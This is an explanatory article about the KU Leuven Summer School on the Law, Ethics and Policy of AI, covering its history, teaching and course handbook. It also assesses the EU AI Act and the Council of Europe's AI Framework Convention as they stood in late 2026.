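# The KU Leuven Summer School on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence

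## What is the summer school, who runs it and who attends?

The KU Leuven Summer School on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence is a short course on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society and how governments should respond. KU Leuven, a university in the Belgian town of Leuven, first ran it in 2021 and had reached the fifth edition by July 2025. The Summer School is mainly for researchers, but officials, lawyers, people from civil society organisations and other professionals can also apply. Participants attend lectures for one to two weeks, can present their own research, and receive a certificate at the end. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar and philosopher, founded the Summer School and was still its academic coordinator in 2025.

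Universitat de Barcelona's *KU Leuven Summer School «Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence»*, an events listing from 2021, reproduces the organisers' launch announcement. They promised an overview of the legal, ethical and policy questions around AI and "algorithm-driven processes more broadly", which could include simpler automated systems that many engineers would not call AI. The course would focus on the European Union, with some attention to AI governance elsewhere. Academics, policy-makers and practitioners would teach it, so that participants would learn how the rules work in practice as well as in theory. The launch was timely because the European Commission had just proposed the regulation that became the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

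Smuha explains the course's design in her *Acknowledgments* to *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (below, the Handbook), a 2025 open-access book that she edited and that grew out of the course. She asked herself what kind of course she would have loved to take as a student, and settled on one that crossed disciplines and covered AI's effects on society comprehensively. In the 2021 announcement, the organisers argued that AI was affecting every domain of life and that nobody could map and assess the opportunities and problems from within a single discipline.

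By 2025, bringing together "a multidisciplinary group of participants" had become part of the school's stated aim. Smuha's call for the fifth edition puts this before the overview that participants will receive. Van der Lek (2025) forwarded the call, as *Announcing the KU Leuven AI Summer School 2025*, to a mailing list of the language-research network CLARIN. In 2021 the organisers had described their approach as "interdisciplinary" and gave this as their reason for working across faculties and departments.

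In 2023, Smuha and Victoria Hendrickx, the course's academic assistant, published a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and interdisciplinarity*, that draws on their experience of running the Summer School. According to the abstract in KU Leuven's *Nathalie Smuha*, a staff profile from 2024, they thought it hard to understand AI's risks and opportunities without several disciplines, but warned that combining them has drawbacks that people sometimes overlook and that need attention if the approach is to work.

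### Who runs it

Smuha was a doctoral researcher when she set up the course, and she credits her supervisor, Geert Van Calster, with encouraging her to take on a "slightly daunting task". The *Acknowledgments* list Sara Van Steyvoort as organisational assistant and Sofia Devroe as academic assistant for the first edition. Hendrickx then took over Devroe's role.

Nathalie Smuha had more policy experience than most doctoral researchers. According to her Columbia Law School lecturer profile, she had worked at the European Commission, where she coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which drafted the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. She also served as a scientific expert for the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and contributed to AI work at UNESCO and the OECD. Before her academic career, she practised law as a member of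 the Brussels and New York bars. This background probably helped her bring officials from European and international institutions to Leuven as lecturers, though she does not say so.

It is less obvious which part of KU Leuven the Summer School belongs to. A reader could easily take it for a project of the Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP), a research centre within the Faculty of Law and Criminology, because Smuha's email signature in 2025 lists that centre first. *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*, an entry on the European AI research platform AI4Europe, puts CiTiP's staff at more than 80 researchers, who specialise in the legal and ethical side of information technology and in intellectual property.

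However, the evidence suggests that the faculty runs the summer school, not CiTiP alone. In 2021 the organisers listed the Faculty of Law as the venue and described a collaboration across faculties and departments, without mentioning CiTiP. The course's website is part of the law faculty's site. Smuha thanks KU Leuven, colleagues at the Faculty of Law and the university's Institute for AI for supporting the Summer School, and she does not name CiTiP either.

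CiTiP appears in the 2025 signature because she had a part-time assistant professorship there. KU Leuven's 2024 profile of her gives her address as the Department of International and European Law. The signature lists both affiliations, with her title as academic coordinator of the Summer School on a separate line.

The Summer School is best described as a law faculty course with help from elsewhere in the university. CiTiP supplies part of the coordinator's post and probably several of the teachers. Its head, Jan De Bruyne, and at least four of its other researchers wrote for the Handbook, and Smuha notes that most of the Handbook's contributors had also been guest lecturers at the Summer School, often for several years. CiTiP may also have given money or office support, but these documents contain no evidence of it.

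According to KU Leuven's *Contact and Legal Notice*, the university's Conference and Event Office, which is outside the faculty, is responsible for the 2025 edition's application site.

It is unclear who would run a sixth edition. Smuha (2025) announced on Bluesky that she was becoming an assistant professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law, and her profile there now lists KU Leuven among her previous employers. She may have kept a role in the Summer School from Canada, or someone in Leuven may have taken over, but there is no public record of a successor.

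### The editions

The Summer School has grown since 2021 from six days to ten and from two study credits to three. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Edition | Dates | Format | ECTS credits | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 28 June to 3 July 2021 | On campus and online | 2 | – |
| Second | September 2022 (full dates unconfirmed) | – | – | – |
| Third | 2023 (dates unconfirmed) | – | – | – |
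| Fourth | 1 to 10 July 2024 | On campus and online | – | 19 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Fifth | 30 June to 9 July 2025 | In Leuven (online option unconfirmed) | 3 | 10 February to 17 March 2025 |

The organisers planned to teach the first edition on campus and prepared an online alternative in case COVID-19 got worse. LSTS (2021), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reported in the week of the course that they did both. SCAI, the AI centre of Sorbonne University, still advertised the 2024 edition as a hybrid event, after the emergency had ended. In her call for 2025, Smuha mentions only Leuven. She may have dropped the online option or just left it out of a short email.

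The only firm date for the second edition comes from the Council of Europe, which reports that Patrick Penninckx, then head of its Information Society Department, presented its work on AI at the Summer School on 16 September 2022. At least part of that year's course was therefore in September, well after the usual weeks around the start of July. The third edition is even less well documented. However, Smuha writes that the course has taken place every year since 2021, and MediaLaws' *Summer School on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on a media-law site, calls the 2024 course the fourth edition, so the third was in 2023.

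An ECTS credit, the European unit of study load, usually represents 25 to 30 hours of work. The two credits for the six-day course in 2021 correspond to 50 to 60 hours, and the three credits for the ten-day course in 2025 to 75 to 90 hours. Both come to roughly eight to ten hours a day, so the extra credit reflects a longer course rather than a more intensive one. That is a lot of hours for lectures alone, so the credits probably also cover reading or other preparation.

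Smuha marked the fifth edition with anniversary activities, most of them open to everyone. One was probably the event announced in the University of Hamburg's *AI Governance in Europe and Globally* (2025), an invitation dated a week before the course began. Smuha was to chair a roundtable where scholars from universities in Uruguay, the United States, Britain and Canada would each describe the state of AI governance in their own jurisdiction, followed by a discussion with the audience. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, would then give a keynote on the future of AI in Europe and take questions.

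It is unclear whether the Summer School took place in 2026. On 31 July 2026 the application site, *AI Summer School 2025*, still showed the previous year's dates, with registration closed. This is weak evidence of a cancellation. KU Leuven may well set up a new site for each edition and leave the old one online, since accounts from earlier editions did not carry over to the 2025 site. The course can also take place in September, as it did in 2022. However, Smuha's move to Toronto gives some reason to think that the course may no longer run every year.

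### Who attends and how they get in

The organisers have always aimed the school primarily at researchers and secondarily at others, but the researchers they target have become more senior. The Barcelona version of the 2021 announcement named postgraduate and PhD students from various disciplines as the main audience. By 2025 Smuha was addressing PhD researchers "as well as more senior researchers and lecturers" from any background, including science, law, philosophy and sociology, and no longer mentioned postgraduate students below doctoral level.

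The change may be smaller than it looks, because a second version of the 2021 text, in AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Summer School*, already had "post-graduate students and researchers", which could include senior academics. The wider audience hardly changed. The texts for both years list civil servants, members of civil society organisations, practitioners and other professionals. The organisers listed policy analysts and lawyers separately in 2021, but both groups could still attend in 2025 as practitioners or professionals. When van der Lek forwarded the 2025 call, she stressed to colleagues that the course was not only for PhD researchers and lecturers.

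KU Leuven selects participants from those who apply. In 2024 and 2025, it accepted applications for about five weeks and closed them in March, more than three months before the course. Applicants to the 2025 edition created an account on the application site, where they applied and later checked the result. The 2024 edition also appeared in the catalogue of AIDA, a European doctoral academy for AI, whose students could have the course added to their AIDA certificate. SCAI warned these students that a place still depended on KU Leuven's selection.

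Participants can present their AI-related research to the others. In 2021 the organisers offered a session for posters and talks, and in 2025 Smuha again offered a research presentation session. Presenting is optional, which suits a course that also admits civil servants and professionals with no research to show. Participants receive a certificate of attendance, with the credits given as an equivalence.

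Few participants are on public record. The Catholic University of Croatia (Hrvatsko katoličko sveučilište) reported that Anto Čartolovni, who leads its Digit-HeaL research lab, attended the first edition. C. Cocito of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) also attended, according to *Summer School on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in VUB's research portal that gives no year. Two people are too few to tell who usually attends, and the sample is skewed because universities tend to publish what their researchers attend, while ministries and companies mostly do not. Smuha describes the participants as people from various countries and disciplines. She dedicated the Handbook to the alumni and writes of them as a community whose curiosity and generosity she had not expected when she started.

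Smuha writes that demand for places "far exceeded the capacity". She gives no figures and, as founder, may be inclined to remember the course as popular, but the selection procedure is consistent with her account. People soon began asking whether she could make the content more widely available, and she responded with the Handbook.

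## What is taught, and by whom?

The Summer School teaches the ethics and law of AI in general, and then looks at AI in particular sectors. The organisers planned this split from the start. In their 2021 announcement on AI4Europe, they listed eleven general subjects, including human rights, data protection, liability and intellectual property, and said most lectures would cover these. They also listed seven sectors: law enforcement, the military, healthcare, public services, education, finance and legal practice.

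No edition has a full public timetable, so the evidence for individual lectures comes mostly from the institutions that employ the lecturers.

### The lectures on record

Gloria González Fuster and Rosamunde Van Brakel both gave guest lectures at the first edition. LSTS announced them without titles.

The best-documented session, held in September 2022, covered what organisations other than the EU were doing about AI. Patrick Penninckx of the Council of Europe explained that a committee there was drafting a legal instrument on AI, based on the organisation's standards for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He thought it could become a global standard, like the Council's Convention on Cybercrime. Penninckx was promoting his employer's project, but participants heard about what became the Framework Convention while governments were still working on it. The session also covered the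 OECD's work on trustworthy AI and on classifying AI systems, as well as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and its initiatives for courts, parliaments and civil servants.

VUB's research portal lists Andres Algaba, of the university's Data Analytics Lab, as a speaker on 6 July 2024, but gives no subject. Algaba may have been a guest lecturer or spoken in the session where participants present their own research.

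A talk on liability has the longest documented run. De Bruyne and Ooms (2025) mention in a footnote that their Handbook chapter, *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of a presentation at the Summer School from 2021 to 2024. They do not say which of them gave it, but De Bruyne seems more likely because he became interested in liability for AI during his doctoral research (Smuha, 2025, *Contributors*).

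### The Handbook as a record of the teaching

For everything else, the Handbook is the fullest public source. Smuha writes in *An Introduction to the Law, Ethics, and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* that many of the Handbook's chapters came out of discussions around the first and later editions of the summer school. She adds in the *Acknowledgments* that the guest lecturers who wrote chapters consolidated the content of their lectures in them.

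She counts most of her 35 fellow authors (at least 18) as guest lecturers but does not name them, so a chapter in the book does not prove that its author taught. Some lecturers, including González Fuster, Penninckx and Algaba, did not write a chapter. The book probably underrepresents the officials who taught, since most of its authors are academics. The few exceptions include Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute and Duuk Baten of SURF, the Dutch research and education network.

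The Handbook follows the 2021 list of topics closely. All seven sectors except legal practice have their own chapter. Smuha moved labour law from the general subjects to the sectors and added a chapter on the media. Human rights, technical standards and international governance were separate subjects in 2021 but have no chapters of their own, although human rights come up throughout the book.

### Foundations and ethics

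The first part of the Handbook covers what AI is and which ethical demands apply to the people who build and use it. KU Leuven researchers Wannes Meert, Tinne De Laet and Luc De Raedt begin with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, and machine reasoning, in which it draws conclusions from formally stated knowledge. Their examples start simple and include figures of a decision tree, a program that plays noughts and crosses, and a network for reasoning about the combined effects of two heartburn medicines.

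Vincent Müller then surveys the philosophy of AI. Stefan Buijsman, Michael Klenk and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that the classical ethical theories are not detailed enough to guide practice. They recommend "Design for Values", which turns values such as privacy into design requirements for a system. Gry Hasselbalch and Aimee Van Wynsberghe close the part with a chapter on power and sustainability, including AI's carbon emissions.

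Laurens Naudts and Anton Vedder wrote the chapter on fairness. According to Smuha's summary, they start from the idea that a fair procedure is not arbitrary. This could mean that people can predict its outcomes, that the decision-maker follows rules set in advance, or that each decision has a rational justification. Software can do well on all three. A hiring algorithm applies the same rules to everybody, and its designers can usually find some correlation in the data to justify them. But it may still shut out people who were already disadvantaged, which many would call unfair.

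Naudts and Vedder conclude that judging fairness also requires a view of what a just society looks like. On a distributive view, fairness depends on who gets jobs, credit, benefits and other goods. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, accepted social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. On a relational view, fairness also depends on how people treat one another. An airport body scanner that recognises only two genders may wrong a transgender passenger even if the passenger catches the flight. Engineers mostly build distributive fairness into software because they can measure it, for instance by comparing how often a system selects men and women. Naudts and Vedder do not reject such measures, but warn that designers cannot settle what is fair on their own.

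In the chapter on responsibility, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue that autonomous machines need not create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame for a harm. They disagree with the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who have argued that if a self-driving car hits a cyclist, nobody is to blame, because nobody controlled what the car did.

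Lauwaert and Oimann first define the claim. The alleged gap concerns moral responsibility, by which they mean being a justified target of punishment or praise. Many people still help to cause such an accident, and the developers certainly have duties. The gap also differs from not knowing how to divide the blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people had made mistakes and it was hard to say how much each had contributed, but they were still responsible. Believers in the gap think that with autonomous AI there may be nobody to blame at all.

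Lauwaert and Oimann say that blaming the machine makes no sense at present, because blame cannot affect it. They instead apply three classical conditions to the people involved. A person is responsible if they helped to cause the outcome, made their own considered decision, and knew or should have known the risks. Matthias and Sparrow add that the person must have control over events once they are under way.

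Lauwaert and Oimann reject this extra condition with an example. A driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. They hold the driver responsible for knowingly taking the risk, despite having no control of the car during the seizure. They think the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of the owner who rides in a self-driving car. Neither can predict the particular accident, but both know what kind can happen.

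The example is a good objection to the control condition, but it is less clear that it applies to every user of AI. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy partly because the risk was unreasonable, whereas someone who chooses a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers may have made the more careful choice. Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that there can be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. This concession matters more for general-purpose AI than for cars, because it is much harder to list in advance what can go wrong.

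Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. We punish people partly to prevent a repeat, and a programmer may achieve that by repairing the system, even if there is nobody to punish. We also punish to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can do too. This argument is less convincing. Companies may repair their systems partly because they expect to be held responsible, and a dead soldier's family may want more than a ceremony. Lauwaert and Oimann claim only that these two purposes fail to show that a gap would be a tragedy, not that it would never matter.

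### The fields of law

The second part of the Handbook covers how far existing law can deal with AI and where it falls short. Pierre Dewitte writes on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. This is hard to reconcile with systems that depend on large amounts of data. Friso Bostoen explains how companies can use algorithms both to undercut their competitors and to collude with them. Evelyne Terryn and Sylvia Martos Marquez find gaps in consumer law through a case study of dark patterns, designs that manipulate people's choices online. Jozefien Vanherpe asks whether an AI system can be an author or inventor. The part ends with Smuha and Karen Yeung's critique of the AI Act.

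The chapter on liability gives the most concrete account of why older rules are hard to apply to AI. People who sue must normally prove their claim, which under the EU's original product liability rules meant showing that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. De Bruyne and Ooms explain that this is difficult with AI because the system may be a black box that changes as it learns, and the companies involved hold most of the evidence. Software developers, hardware producers, data suppliers and users may all have contributed to the damage. There may also be no obvious malfunction, as when a diagnostic tool gives the wrong diagnosis.

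Legislators can require companies to disclose evidence, or they can reverse the burden of proof so that the defendant has to show it was not at fault. They can also tell courts to presume part of the victim's case unless the defendant disproves it. The European Commission combined disclosure with such presumptions in the AI Liability Directive, which was still a proposal when De Bruyne and Ooms wrote.

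If a company breached a duty under the AI Act and its system then injured somebody, the proposal would require the victim to prove the breach and that the system's output led to the injury. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court could presume that it had. The victim would then not have to prove the step that requires looking inside the system, which is probably the hardest one for an outsider. The revised Product Liability Directive, a companion measure, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect, or the link between defect and damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim can show that the defect or link is likely.

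De Bruyne and Ooms doubt that these rules would work the same way everywhere, because national courts would still decide what many of the terms mean. For example, the proposed AI Liability Directive relies on "fault", which Belgian law traditionally finds only if the person acted freely and could judge the consequences. The proposal does not settle whether this requirement still applies, so victims with similar injuries could win in one country and lose in another. De Bruyne and Ooms say they kept the chapter introductory, for readers without legal training, because it came from the Summer School talk, which gives some idea of the level of the teaching.

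Their complaint is typical of the book. In *Concluding Remarks*, Smuha writes that nearly every author found shortcomings in the law, especially in its protection of individual rights. Some pointed to gaps in the rules and others to weak enforcement. She still wants people to invoke laws that predate AI, even if they fit it imperfectly.

### Policing and the other sectors

The third part is about how the effects of AI depend on where people use it, and covers education, the media, healthcare data, financial services, work, policing, public administration and armed conflict. Van Brakel, who wrote the chapter on policing, also lectured at the first edition of the summer school in 2021. Her lecture may have been quite different from the chapter, since parts of the chapter deal with legislation from 2023 and 2024.

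Her subject is predictive policing, in which the police use data to forecast crime and try to prevent it. Predictive mapping forecasts where crime will happen. Police forces in Europe have used it mostly against burglary, adjusting their patrols to the areas the software marks as risky. Predictive identification forecasts who will commit a crime or become a victim. The police in Amsterdam work with the Top400, a list of 400 people aged 12 to 24 whose behaviour is a nuisance but who have not committed serious offences. Those on the list receive intensive counselling, and the police keep watch on them and their families.

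There is little evidence that any of this reduces crime. The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated a pilot of PRECOBS, a German mapping system. It found only moderate effects and found it difficult to judge whether the software had helped to reduce burglaries. The police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart stopped using PRECOBS because they had too little crime data for reliable predictions, and Kent Police in England gave up an American system, PredPol, in 2019. Predictive identification has had almost no official evaluations.

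An Italian system did better at predicting which areas of Milan would become hotspots, with a reliability of 70 per cent. But Van Brakel warns that accurate predictions don't necessarily reduce crime. Burglars may move to another area when more police turn up. Officers also record more crime where they patrol more, and predictions based on those records can then send them back to the same neighbourhoods.

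Data protection law offers only partial help. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive covers the police's use of personal data, but the Dutch police decided that their mapping system, CAS, did not process any, since a map of likely burglaries names nobody. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey reads the law more broadly. She argues that the data can count as personal because of their purpose or effect, since the police use the map to decide how to treat people in the marked areas. If the police are right, the directive gives people no protection against CAS. The AI Act would not fill that gap, because it prohibits some predictions about individuals but not predictions about places.

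Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The directive gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but does not specify what the reviewer must do. Some officers defer to the software, while others are reluctant to use it. Van Brakel prefers independent oversight that includes the communities most affected. She considers the ethics committee of West Midlands Police in England a promising example because its membership is diverse and it publishes its reports in full. However, she thinks such committees should pay their members properly instead of relying on goodwill.

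Her main argument is that when the police interfere with fundamental rights, they have to show that the measure is necessary and proportionate. It is hard to see how they could do so for a technology that nobody has shown to work. This argument doesn't rule out that predictive policing might turn out to be useful, because it puts the burden of proof on the police.

Van Brakel goes further and asks whether the money would be better spent on mentoring, youth sports and community policing. She argues this only briefly and does not examine the alternatives as closely as the software. Her evidence of harm is mixed. It includes research on biased data, but also one Amsterdam mother's testimony and the allegations in a lawsuit over a Florida sheriff's secret list of schoolchildren.

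### Where the emphasis falls

According to the contents page of Smuha's book, the chapters on sectors take up about 170 pages, those on fields of law about 130, and those on foundations and ethics about 115. The longest chapter, at 33 pages, is on the AI Act. Several of the sector chapters are also mainly legal, so law takes up more of the book than those 130 pages. The chapter on armed conflict, for instance, is about whether international humanitarian law is adequate for AI.

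Nearly all of the book is about harms from systems that people already use. Neither the chapter titles nor Smuha's chapter summaries mention catastrophic risks from highly capable AI, such as humans losing control of it or terrorists using it to make biological weapons. The closest topic is autonomous weapons, and that discussion is mainly about who is responsible and which laws apply. Some lecturers may have covered catastrophic risks, especially in later editions, but there is no record of it.

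This emphasis seems deliberate. Smuha worries that a long fascination with artificial beings makes people "overly focused on what AI could do" and distracts them from what it is doing now. She also thinks that treating AI as entirely new suits those who want to avoid regulation, because it lets them ignore the lessons of earlier technologies. These reasons support teaching present harms more strongly than they support leaving out future ones. Smuha herself argues that regulators should not wait until they know a technology's long-term effects, which applies to catastrophic risks too.

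## What does the course's handbook say about the EU AI Act, and does it still hold?

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) doubt that the law will protect people much. They argue that it declares admirable principles and then largely lets AI companies judge whether they have met them. Most of their criticism still holds in December 2026, and several later changes support it. Their prediction of weak protection remains untested, because the duties they examine most closely now start in December 2027.

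### How the Act works

The AI Act sets rules according to how risky a use of AI is. It prohibits some practices, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, or using emotion recognition at work and in schools. It permits high-risk uses under conditions. Some high-risk uses are in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration.

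Some systems are also subject to transparency duties. Users must be told that a chatbot is not human, and companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses a "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Almost no new duties apply to other AI systems.

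The rules take effect in stages. The last of them are expected to apply in August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | AI Act | Summer School |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | Two months before the first edition |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication | Two days after the fourth edition |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | Between the fourth and fifth editions |
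| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Under a month after the fifth edition |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply | – |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems begin | – |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin | – |

The first three classes were therefore studying a proposal. By the fourth edition the text was final, but none of it applied yet.

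### The risk categories

Smuha coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, and Yeung was a member. In 2019 the group recommended new legal safeguards and a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission ignored the precautionary part and proposed to regulate high-risk AI much like toys or fertilisers. Smuha and Yeung may be harder on the Act because it fell short of the group's advice, but they explain their criticisms in detail.

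They object that a list of risky uses will always miss some. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas of Annex III, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation. Member states mostly cannot fill the gaps, because the Act is meant to make the rules uniform across the EU.

Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, can also exempt a system on the list from the high-risk duties by deciding that it poses no significant risk. Smuha and Yeung think this undermines the legal certainty the list was meant to provide. But providers have to justify the decision and register the system, and regulators can overrule them. The Act also denies this exemption to systems that profile individuals, a category that covers many of the most worrying uses.

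The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Smuha and Yeung call this threshold arbitrary, since smaller models can be dangerous too. They mistakenly describe it as a measure of the amount of training data rather than of computation, but the mistake doesn't affect their objection. The best reply is that the Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it as posing a systemic risk.

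### A hiring program under the Act

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. Annex III lists this use, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling them, so the company cannot avoid the high-risk duties. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". It must also check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, write instructions for employers and make sure a person can oversee the program.

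Suppose the company's tests show that the program ranks women below men with similar experience. The company retrains the program, which shrinks the difference, and decides that the remaining difference is acceptable. It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the program in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before the first sale. Among Annex III systems, only certain biometric ones need an outside assessment.

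This gap worries Smuha and Yeung most. The company earns money from the program and also decides how much risk of discrimination the applicants should bear. A private employer that buys the program usually doesn't have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies and companies that provide public services.

A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority and ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision. But she cannot detect the bias from her own rejection, because it becomes visible only across many applicants. The authority needs sufficient reason to suspect a risk before it can evaluate the program.

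Defenders of the Act can answer that the company has to keep records, which the authority can demand, and risks large fines. Discrimination law still applies, whatever the company considered acceptable. These are real deterrents, but they only work if somebody investigates.

### The borrowing from product-safety law

The procedure comes from EU product law. Since 1985, the EU has set "essential requirements" for many goods and left the technical details to standards bodies. Manufacturers mostly certify their own products, but a private inspection body, called a notified body, has to approve some sensitive ones first. The approach lets goods move freely across the EU, and Smuha and Yeung think market integration was also the AI Act's main purpose.

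They cite two pieces of evidence that the approach protects people badly. The first is a study by Larson and Jordan that compared toy recalls in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, with recalls in the US, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. The second is the scandal over the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received the implants. A German notified body had certified them, but under the option PIP had chosen, the notified body audited the company's quality management and did not have to inspect the implants.

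The toy figures are suggestive, but recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys, so I would not attribute the whole difference to self-certification. PIP had an outside inspector, so its case is stronger evidence for a narrower point, that requiring one for AI would not be enough if the inspector only read documents.

The case for the product-safety model is mostly practical. *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Malik and Solaiman, 2025) notes that the model uses regulatory structures the EU already has, but warns that the Act may inherit their limitations. Companies also know their own systems best, and checking every high-risk system before sale would take many expert officials. Several governments have been late to set up even the lighter system. These delays make licensing look unrealistic, but they are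 also a problem for the Act, which relies on the same authorities to catch bad systems after sale.

### Standards and fundamental rights

The Act uses vague terms such as "acceptable" risk, so companies want to know what will satisfy the law. They can follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who claims that a company that follows one broke the rules has to prove it. Smuha and Yeung expect most providers to take this route, which would let two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, decide much of what the Act requires in practice.

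They give several reasons to distrust the result. Large companies tend to dominate standards committees, while campaign groups lack the money and time to take part. The experts are mostly engineers who know little about human rights law. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, and the public has to pay to read it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers the best reply. The Commission reviews the substance of each standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law, so the standards bodies don't have the last word. Smuha and Yeung already knew of this power and considered it limited. The review also comes too late to do much to help campaign groups influence the drafting.

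Their deeper objection is that nobody can turn a fundamental right into a measurement. CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", but whether an interference with a right is justified depends on the circumstances. The hiring program shows that they are at least partly right. A standard can specify how to measure the difference between men and women, but no number can determine how much difference is justified. The standard could still require the company to measure the difference and record why it accepted whatever difference remained, so that an authority or court could examine the record.

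### The law in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start, and postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year. The legislators blamed delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities, and wrote that they did not want to lower the level of protection. They left most of the high-risk requirements unchanged apart from the start dates.

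The delay strengthens the criticism of standards, because the duties could have started without them if they were optional in practice. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and according to European Parliament Research, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, only one had become a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for providers' quality management systems, so it concerns how a company organises its work, which is also what the inspectors audited at PIP. Later standards may require more testing of the AI systems themselves.

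The hurry has also made public participation less useful. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the public enquiry remains open to all stakeholders. But if a draft passes the enquiry, the two bodies can skip the final vote, and any comments wait until the next version. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

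Two less visible provisions also support Smuha and Yeung's argument. One is a grace period that was already in the Act and that the European Union has now clarified. If a company sells the first copy of its hiring program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that program to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to sell early and then avoid updating the design. Systems used by public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

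The other provision concerns providers who declare that their system is not high-risk. They still have to register it, but the register no longer includes a short summary of their reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and campaign groups have less information.

Other changes weaken the criticism. Smuha and Yeung complained that public authorities were too far from the real decisions. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records and impose fines. If OpenAI sold a hiring program that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. A small company selling a hiring program that ran on somebody else's model would still answer to a national authority. In both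 cases the provider would certify the program itself.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This is a much milder step than imposing a fine or ordering a recall.

The EU has also shown that it can extend the Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The original list of prohibitions missed these systems, as Smuha and Yeung would have expected, but the legislators added them about two years after the Act's publication.

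The Omnibus does not change Smuha and Yeung's central argument. Most providers of Annex III systems will still assess their own compliance, and nobody has shown how a technical test could determine whether a risk to a fundamental right is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung expected the first evidence of the Act's effectiveness at the end of 2026, but for high-risk systems it will now probably not come before 2028.

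### The Framework Convention

Penninckx told the 2022 class that the Council of Europe's planned AI treaty could become a global standard. The Council opened the treaty, called the Framework Convention, for signature on 5 September 2024 and calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must assess the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people a way to complain and enough information to challenge important decisions.

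The final scope has large exceptions. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other companies each party can either apply the treaty's rules directly or take "other measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The parties' own representatives monitor compliance.

By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay, but not China, India or any African country. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months, according to *Framework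 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It therefore cannot enter into force before February 2027.

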